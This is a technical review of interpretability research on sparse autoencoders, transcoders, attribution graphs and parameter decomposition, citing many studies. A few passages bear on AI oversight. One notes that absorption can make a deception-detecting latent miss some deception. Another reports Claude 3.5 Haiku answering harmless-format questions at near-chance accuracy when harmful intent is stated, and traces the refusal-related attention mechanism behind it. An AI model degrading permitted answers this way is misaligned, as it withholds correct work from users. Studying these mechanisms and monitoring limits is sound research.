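Makelov and colleagues may have found a sparse autoencoder failing to recover a feature in GPT-2 small. On one task, the position of a name in the sentence was a simple property with two values, but the autoencoder spread it over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

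Sparsity also favors latents that combine several features, such as "French text about a dog". Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. It explained 55 percent of their variance with about four active latents per vector. In related work, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". These analyses covered only decoder vectors, so they can't show whether the model itself represents Einstein as a single feature.

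### Absorption

Absorption is more serious than splitting because a latent can appear to have a clear meaning and still fail to fire on some tokens it should cover. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "the word is *short*" have directions w₁ and w₂, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The token "short" has both features, so its activation is w₁ + w₂.

An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs this vector with both latents at 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. In another SAE, the S latent could be off on this token and the "short" latent could add w₁ + w₂ by itself. With decoder vectors of length 1, that latent needs an activation of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. The number of active latents also falls from two to one. Both SAEs reconstruct every token perfectly, so training with the sparsity penalty favours the one whose S latent is off on this token.

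Gradient descent can reach this solution in small steps. Shi and colleagues describe a family of SAEs in which the S latent has encoder vector e₁ = w₁ − δw₂ and the "short" latent has decoder vector w₂ + δw₁. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the reconstruction stays perfect and the penalty falls steadily.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy model with four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the more specific feature was present.

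They then found it in Gemma 2 2B. One latent identified tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", which a linear probe classified correctly. A latent for "short" was active instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction.

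Ablating the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of the word. After the researchers removed the S component from the latent's decoder vector, ablating it had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the latent carried the spelling information.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rate reached about 35 percent of the words that the probe classified correctly. The measure depends on thresholds set by hand and covers only first letters. It also misses cases in which several latents jointly replace the general one, so Chanin and colleagues think it underestimates absorption.

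Absorption is evidence against SAEs, because the SAE failed to recover the toy features correctly even though they were sparse and perfectly linear. Absorption is a particular problem for monitoring, since a latent that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

### Hedging

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that their small inner groups of latents mix correlated features into individual latents. An SAE does this when it has too few latents for all the features.

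Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 30 percent of tokens and together with feature 2 on another 10 percent, and feature 2 never occurs alone. The SAE has a single latent, which uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. If that direction is feature 1's direction, w₁, the latent reconstructs feature 1 exactly and misses feature 2, giving an average squared error of 0.1. Turning the latent's direction 17 degrees towards feature 2's direction, w₂, lowers the error to 0.07. This makes the latent a mixture of the two features, and a sparsity penalty does not discourage the mixing because the latent is active on the same tokens as before.

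An SAE may have a latent for one feature but none for another. If the two features occur together less often than chance would predict, the latent's direction includes a negative component of the missing feature. If they occur independently, the latent represents only its own feature, but the SAE's decoder bias includes the missing feature's average contribution.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to each trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder vector should shift along the new latent's direction. The old decoder vectors shifted this way more than expected by chance at every width tested from 128 to 65,536 latents, and most strongly in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed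 most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

Narrow SAEs suffer from hedging, wide SAEs from absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs from some of both. When features form a hierarchy, hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two errors can partly cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, weighting the inner group's loss by 0.25 produced a nearly perfect Matryoshka SAE. In Gemma 2 2B, moderate weights improved several benchmark scores, but no single weight can balance the two errors for every feature.

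One of those scores was Targeted Probe Perturbation, which checks whether removing latents for one concept affects only that concept. Chanin later concluded in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers should not use it or a related metric, Spurious Correlation Removal, to evaluate SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that an oracle with the exact feature values ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on these tests in this audit. The benchmark evidence for balancing is therefore weaker than it first appeared, though it also included better results on probing.

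Hedging is a fault of the sparse autoencoder when the model gives the features separate directions. If the model gives correlated features overlapping directions, as Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders did, a latent that mixes those features may describe the model correctly even though it doesn't match the list of properties in the text.

### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE's latents also depend on the random weights at the start of training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) paired the latents of SAEs that differed only in these weights. It counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of them. SAEs with 131,000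 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent.

Training more SAEs did not remove the differences. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good descriptions, so another run may not find a latent even if it is interpretable.

Agreement between SAEs was lower for wider SAEs and higher after longer training. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU SAEs had found that over 90 percent of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the model's features.

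*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence of SAEs. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only decoder vectors. The two studies also used different models, layers and SAE widths.

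Removing stable latents raised the model's loss much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to account for the unstable ones being active less often. Automated descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings, such as a fragment of a word, 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable ones.

The unstable latents from different runs tended to fall within the same subspace, so they were not just noise. An SAE can cover a subspace in several equally good ways. One run might cover a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another covers the same plane with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction's cosine similarity with its nearest counterpart is 0.5, so none would count as shared.

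This explanation probably accounts for only part of the instability. The shared subspace had an effective size of about 60 percent of the layer's dimensions, so it gives little information about any particular latent. The explanation does suggest that keeping the latents that recur could help. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the most reproducible latents of several runs, and after brief further training these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

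### Models with random weights

As with descriptions of neurons, researchers need to know how well SAEs would score on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights, then scored automated descriptions of the latents.

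In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Both versions scored far above a control in which each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained version, consistent with the earlier result from a one-layer transformer with shuffled weights.

Random networks can have interpretable latents because text is already sparse. Any given word is rare, and a random network still carries information about which word it received. A latent that fires on "Tuesday" is easy to describe in a trained or random network, but even if the description is accurate, the latent isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about days.

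Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from random models by measuring how many different tokens a latent responded to. In trained models, this number increased in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract features, whereas in random models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. The problem is therefore mainly with the interpretability score, which can be high for simple and abstract latents alike.

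### Dictionaries that barely learn

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and instead restricted what the SAE could learn. One version had its decoder fixed at random directions, and another had its encoder fixed at random. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder vectors could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

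These are the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, using the better of two random starts for the fixed decoder and encoder:

| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing one fact and preserving others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
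| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The scores for automated descriptions were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The soft-frozen SAE's decoder vectors could still have learned a good deal. Each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A vector that starts perpendicular to a feature direction could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in this model.

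The SAE with a fixed decoder is a cleaner test of the decoder directions, and it did clearly worse at editing. Its good result in detecting concepts is less surprising, because detection depends on when latents are active, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder was trained. The fixed encoder is the relevant comparison for detection, and it scored 0.64 against 0.72. Even a random encoder benefits from choosing the best of more than 70,000 latents for each concept.

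Across the tested layers and models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of detection and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Shi and colleagues add that trained SAEs did much better than one with a fixed random decoder in another study, which tested whether researchers could control a known circuit by changing a few latents. Training therefore matters, but several popular benchmarks are poor measures of how much. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

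A separate experiment measured recovery directly, using artificial data with 3,200 features. Each feature had a random direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active at a time. The SAEs trained on this data had 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, but the three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others between 7 and 9 percent, mostly the common features, even though all four designs explained 71 percent of the variance.

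This was a hard test. By the rough formula given earlier for random sets, a threshold readout would need about 840 dimensions to identify 20 active features out of 3,200, even if it were given every feature's direction. Real SAEs may face an easier task, or a harder one if their features are correlated. But the experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding most of the features.

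### Linear probes usually detect concepts better

When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, a linear probe trained on labeled examples usually works better than an SAE. In the task of identifying a word's first letter, no Gemma Scope SAE matched the probes. The latents for a given letter missed many words starting with it in SAEs with few active latents, and fired on too many words starting with other letters in SAEs with many active latents.

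Shi and colleagues review a broader comparison by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who tested four settings where SAEs might be expected to help: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. In all four, probes that used SAE latents did worse on average than logistic regression on the original activations, although they did better on some datasets. Adding SAE latents to a collection of other methods did not consistently improve the collection's performance.

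One reply is that researchers can use an SAE to find concepts that nobody had labelled, whereas they must choose a concept before training a probe. These comparisons don't test that use. A model may also have no single feature for a concept that people find natural, in which case a probe could still detect the concept by combining several features.

That reply doesn't work for first letters, because the "short" experiment showed that the model had a usable direction for S and that the SAE's main latent for it failed to fire. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging and absorption are among the main reasons SAEs do worse than probes, but nobody has yet measured how much of the gap they explain.

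### Dark matter

SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained. The difference between the activation and its reconstruction, h − ĥ, is sometimes called dark matter. It shrinks as SAEs get wider, but slowly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Joshua Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance as

0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317)

where N is the number of latents. By this formula, an SAE with 16,384 latents leaves 31 percent unexplained, and one with 64 times as many still leaves 22 percent. The formula never goes below 18.6 percent, but that is an extrapolation beyond the widths they tested and not a proven limit.

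Some of the residual probably consists of features too rare to have their own latent. A wider SAE could find those. Some of it may have no sparse structure. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors, which contain no features, and found that extra latents barely reduced the error. If real activations include a similar component, widening the SAE would leave most of it unexplained.

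But the residual isn't pure noise. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues could partly predict it from the activation with a linear map, with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the SAE. They could predict its squared length better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Wide SAEs also tended to make large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones.

A linear map can predict an SAE's residual even when the SAE has missed no features. If an SAE reconstructed every activation h as 0.9h, for example, the residual would be exactly 0.1h, which a linear map would predict perfectly. Dark matter therefore shows that an SAE's reconstruction is incomplete, but it does not show what is missing or that many features remain undiscovered.

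### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens, often 10 to 50 percent. These dense latents are hard to name from the texts that activate them, and many researchers suspected they were a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* by removing the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before.

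Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because an SAE's latents can't be negative. If the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative, the SAE needs one latent for each sign. If that quantity is rarely close to zero, one of the two latents is active on almost every token.

Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents tracked how far a token was from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. A model needs this information at every token, for example to predict when a sentence will end. In the last layers, some dense latents raised the scores of tokens that start with a particular letter. One of these was active on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens whose scores it affected most started with R.

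Another group of latents lay mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. Ablating one pair of these latents made the model's predictions more certain. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the final normalisation step fixed, which suggests that the model uses this direction to control its confidence by changing the length of the residual vector.

The most unusual group of latent pairs seemed to change meaning from text to text. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from a search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from press conferences. Steering with such a pair often moved the model's writing towards the topic that the latent had marked in the same text. A judge that had seen examples from other texts usually couldn't tell which of the two latents the result matched. These latents might track the current topic,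 or they might represent a general property that nobody has worked out how to describe.

The retraining experiment is strong evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, though not that each one is a separate feature. These results count against the assumption that all features are sparse, but not against the idea that features are directions. A penalty that discourages dense latents, such as the one in Gemma Scope 2, may make an SAE easier to interpret partly because the SAE then omits information that the model uses all the time.

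### Features on circles and curves

Some features need more than one direction to represent. Engels and colleagues found that language models place the days of the week in order on a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

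Another example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line, which it has to do to break text at a fixed width. In a 2025 study that Shi and colleagues review, Anthropic researchers found that the model represents this count along a curve in a small subspace.

A curve could be useful because it would let one neuron respond to a single count. On a circle, each point lies farther out in its own direction than any other point, so a neuron with a threshold can fire only on that point. If the counts lay on a straight line, the neuron could detect "more than 40" but could not fire only on 40.

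An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. It can use four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, which can rebuild any point exactly but usually need two of them to be active. It can also place many latents around the circle and activate only the one nearest the point. For the days of the week, seven latents can rebuild every day exactly using one at a time, so sparsity favours the second solution. The SAE then learns a separate latent for each day, with nothing to show that the days form a circle.

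For a continuous feature such as hue, one active latent always leaves some error. If hues are spread evenly around the circle, the average error is 18 percent of the squared length with four latents, 6.4 percent with seven and 1.7 percent with 14. Adding latents keeps reducing the error, so the SAE will tend to split the feature ever more finely, even if the model has no finer categories.

Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for latents that each cover one part of a curve, and "capture" for a small group of latents that together reconstruct the whole curve. On artificial data with known shapes, capture worked best when the number of active latents matched the structure of the data. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active, and many of the latents active for each point were redundant when more were active. In Llama 3.1 8B, sparse autoencoders mixed capture and tiling, covering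 some parts of a shape in unnecessary detail and other parts several times.

This mismatch can explain some of the other failures. Two training runs can cover the same curve with different latents, which would look like instability. Shi and colleagues note that latents from different runs agreed better within individual shapes than overall. Steering with a single latent can also push an activation off the curve. For instance, doubling the strength of a Wednesday latent produces a point twice as far from the centre as any day of the week.

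To recover whole shapes, Bhalla and colleagues group the latents after training. They record only whether each latent is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = 0), and fit an Ising model, a tool from physics, which gives each pattern of active latents a probability proportional to

exp(Σᵢ bᵢsᵢ + Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together, after accounting for all the other latents, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Latents for Wednesday and Thursday, for example, would rarely be active on the same token. Either kind of coupling can indicate that two latents belong to the same shape, but similar decoder directions alone are not a reliable guide to this.

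On the artificial data, the couplings divided the latents into groups that matched the true shapes, and the groups could reproduce those shapes without any labels. In the language model, the method found both known and new shapes. But some latents respond to parts of several shapes, which makes any grouping done after training unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues see the method as the best option until researchers can look for such shapes directly. *Tree SAE* builds relations between latents into the training, but these relations are hierarchical and so do not fit the days of the week.

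Circles and curves are evidence against the common idea that a feature is a single direction, with the size of the activation along it showing how strongly the feature is present. They are less of a problem for a broader view of linear representation, in which a feature can be a small subspace together with the shape its values trace out. The days of the week, for example, form a circle in a plane, and two linear readings, one for each axis, locate any day on it. Several such subspaces can overlap in superposition, as single directions do.

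## From features to the steps of a computation

Even a complete list of the features active on each token would not explain how a model reached its answer. Suppose a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin are all active. The model may have computed the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Or it may have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, in which case the Texas feature makes no difference to the answer. To find out, researchers have to measure which features affect which others.

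### Transcoders and the links between latents

SAE latents in the residual stream make such measurements awkward, because MLP layers lie between them. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a sum of many features, so the effect of an earlier latent on a later one changes with everything else in the text. A transcoder avoids this difficulty by standing in for the MLP layer. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP layer's input and learns to match the layer's output. Latent i, with activation zᵢ and decoder vector dᵢ, adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and a latent j in a later layer reads the stream with its own encoder vector eⱼ. Latent i therefore contributes

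zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ)

directly to latent j's reading. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The dot product is a virtual weight, and many virtual weights are interference, as Turner and colleagues found. Studying one prompt at a time avoids part of that problem, because an inactive latent contributes nothing.

These links describe the transcoder, so they describe the model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates it. Shi and colleagues report conflicting evidence on how good the approximation is. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but the Gemma Scope team found them worse than SAEs in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Differences in tuning may explain the conflict.

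Training a separate transcoder for each layer can also produce long chains of near-identical latents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a path of length seven for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", made entirely of latents for Copenhagen. They prefer a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single latent can then replace the whole chain.

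Using a cross-layer transcoder makes the result easier to read, but it can hide real steps. With separate transcoders, the Copenhagen latents activated latents for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. If the model works this way, the cross-layer version leaves out that interaction.

### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

A replacement model has a cross-layer transcoder in place of all the MLP layers but keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million latents, built for an 18-layer model. They chose prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of them. Small errors matter because each layer passes its errors on to the next.

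To study a single prompt, the researchers add back what the latents failed to reconstruct at every layer and token. They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation scale at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original output by construction, and each latent's reading is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the computation.

An attribution graph records these contributions. Its nodes are the active latents at each token, the token embeddings, the error terms and the scores of likely output tokens. An edge's strength is the source's activation multiplied by the total weight of its direct paths to the target, including paths through attention heads.

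Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, then

B = A + A² + A³ + …

adds up the influence of one node on another along paths of every length. For example, if a latent supplies 80 percent of the input to the "Austin" score, and the word "Dallas" supplies half of that latent's input, this path gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.4. Removing the nodes and edges with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

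The researchers then use their judgement to label the remaining latents and group those that play the same role. For example, when a model had to complete the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing a group of latents in that model and checking whether later latents and the output respond as predicted. For pairs of latents, the influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers.

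### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used this method on the Dallas prompt with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which activated a group that raises the score of "Austin". Latents for "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals, and this group also promoted "Austin". Another path led from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a more direct association.

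Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing that group made the model answer with something other than a capital.

The most convincing test replaced the middle step, the state. The researchers took latents for California from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them on the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the Texas latents. The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must be able to use its representation of the state to find the capital. Some swaps with places that were not US states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention.

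Some computations need an intermediate step because a single latent can't do them alone. Suppose a latent adds a contribution from each of two digits and should fire only when the digits sum to 5. Its readings for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its readings for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both totals contain the same contributions. If the latent fires on both correct pairs, that total is positive, so at least one of the readings for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must also be positive, and the latent fires wrongly on that pair.

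Ameisen and colleagues found such an intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59. Some latents responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. A parallel path estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit.

### Errors, inactive latents and fixed attention

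Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does on each prompt.

Reconstruction error is one reason for the failures. An error term can affect later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source.

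A graph of active latents also leaves out any latent whose inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote saying it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, we therefore have to explain why these latents are inactive. Splitting also complicates these graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", but found no latent that was active on all twelve.

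The most serious omission is how attention patterns form. Because the method fixes the attention weights, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to a particular token. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to latents active just after the correct option, but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the answer.

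Attention can be broken down in a similar way to the MLP layers. Before scaling, a head's score for an earlier token is the dot product of a query computed from the current token's stream and a key computed from the earlier token's. If each stream is a sum of latents' directions, the score is a sum over pairs of latents, one at each token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) used these interactions between latents to explain attention patterns and added them to attribution graphs. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents.

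### Multiple-choice questions with harmful intent

In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, a preliminary note from Anthropic in November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied a case that depends on attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, which is close to guessing. A model that consistently avoided the right answer would have scored near zero.

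Despite the statements, the model usually still represented the right option as correct. Latents that mark a correct answer were more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93 percent of cases. But the attention heads that normally retrieve the right option were often attending to the wrong one, so a late layer was not reversing a correct choice.

The researchers traced this to a latent that is active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. On the query side, this latent interacts with latents for harmful phrases on earlier tokens, which lowers attention to those tokens. In one of the relevant heads, the interaction's strength was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. This effect competes with the one that normally draws attention to the correct answer.

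Steering negatively on this one refusal latent restored accuracy to 93 percent. Steering only the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, which is good evidence that the effect works through attention.

The account of harm detection is less complete. Weakening the harm latent on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, though strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent. Several latents may detect harm together, and error terms interacted with the refusal latent in ways the researchers could not explain. The base model, before its training as an assistant, still scored 100 percent with the harmful statements, so later training must have either created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions.

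### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers outside Anthropic can also trace circuits in open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for building attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia describes later versions by several groups. But someone first has to train transcoders for each model. Arora and colleagues avoided this training by using the model's own neurons as nodes, which also removes reconstruction error.

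They tested the approach on agreement between subjects and verbs in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let M be the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the other. A neuron's attribution is

Δa × ∂M/∂a

where Δa is the difference in the neuron's activation between this sentence and one that starts with "The secretary". The gradient estimates how much M changes per unit of activation.

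Ordinary gradients can be misleading in a deep network, so Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP. It computes gradients in a linearised copy of the model, holding the attention weights, the normalisation scale and part of the SiLU function fixed. It also halves gradients wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Otherwise, the method would credit the full value of a product g × u to g and again to u, counting it twice.

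They then kept the neurons with the highest attributions and set all the others to their averages. The circuit's faithfulness is

(M with the circuit − M with everything ablated) / (M in the full model − M with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit scores 1, and ablating it while keeping everything else should give a score of 0. Of the model's more than 450,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control its behaviour, and about 200 came close to both ideal scores.

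Circuits made of SAE latents were about as small as those made of neurons. By contrast, Shi and colleagues report that earlier work by Samuel Marks and colleagues explained most of the behaviour in Pythia 70M with about 100 latents but needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations. In their own tests, circuits made of output coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits made of activations. RelP closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and latents.

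Ameisen and colleagues had also found that transcoders worked considerably better than neurons. But they selected neurons by activation size rather than by estimated effect on the output, so their comparison doesn't test Arora and colleagues' method.

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons in the chat version of the same Llama model. They picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Steering five groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but steering the "state" group did not.

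The match between the models is striking, but the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand. Some of the labels are also loose. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un".

A test of a single neuron is more persuasive because it used all 50 questions in the dataset. The neuron's description was about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Rescaling its activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most examples.

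Even a small set of neurons can have complicated connections. For subject–verb agreement, a circuit drawn from the 1,000 most important neurons needed about 100,000 links between them to reach 80 percent faithfulness. Knowing what individual neurons mean would make such a circuit easier to read, but its connections would still be complicated.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

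Transcoders learn new weights that imitate a layer. Parameter decomposition splits the model's existing weights into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using the method called VPD. For each weight matrix W in the attention and MLP layers, they wrote

Wx = (r₁ · x)s₁ + (r₂ · x)s₂ + … + Δx

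Each subcomponent reads its input along one direction, rᵢ, and writes along another, sᵢ. The remainder Δ makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix, and training keeps Δ small.

A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies every subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. The output must therefore stay about the same whether a subcomponent with importance 0 is fully on, partly on or off. The researchers choose some of these numbers at random and others adversarially, to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties reduce the number of important subcomponents on each token and the number of tokens on which each subcomponent is important.

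Testing many combinations makes the requirement much stricter. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing only one changes the output, even though removing both doesn't, so the method has to count both as important. The requirement also discourages splitting one general mechanism into many narrow variants with only one marked as important on each text, because switching on the others would make VPD's output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

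The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the researchers increased the number available eightfold, while the number of working transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the number available. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes an earlier method that passed a similar test on a toy model with five features in two dimensions. The method found five directions and left the spare subcomponents close to zero.

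VPD also splits the attention matrices, and its subcomponents usually span several heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent reduced that attention in several heads, including some that researchers would not normally identify as previous-token heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce the prediction with all others switched off, and found a set of six. These gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when an adversary could switch the others partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph optimised to withstand such changes had 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 0.443.

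The six subcomponents lay on two real paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting the verb "lost", but they did not include the parts that suppress competing predictions. Other small circuits may have similar gaps, including the neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement, because Arora and colleagues also ablated everything outside the circuit at once.

VPD's decomposition is far from exact. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the level it had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The decomposition also failed under a stronger adversary, so some subcomponents labeled unimportant do matter in certain combinations.

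### What the number of subcomponents suggests

The main decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 were important on each token. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, so there were fewer subcomponents than neurons, even counting the subcomponents in the attention layers. In the second layer, the two MLP matrices together had 462 subcomponents, compared with 3,072 neurons. Linsefors, a co-author of the VPD study, cites this count as evidence against superposition among MLP neurons.

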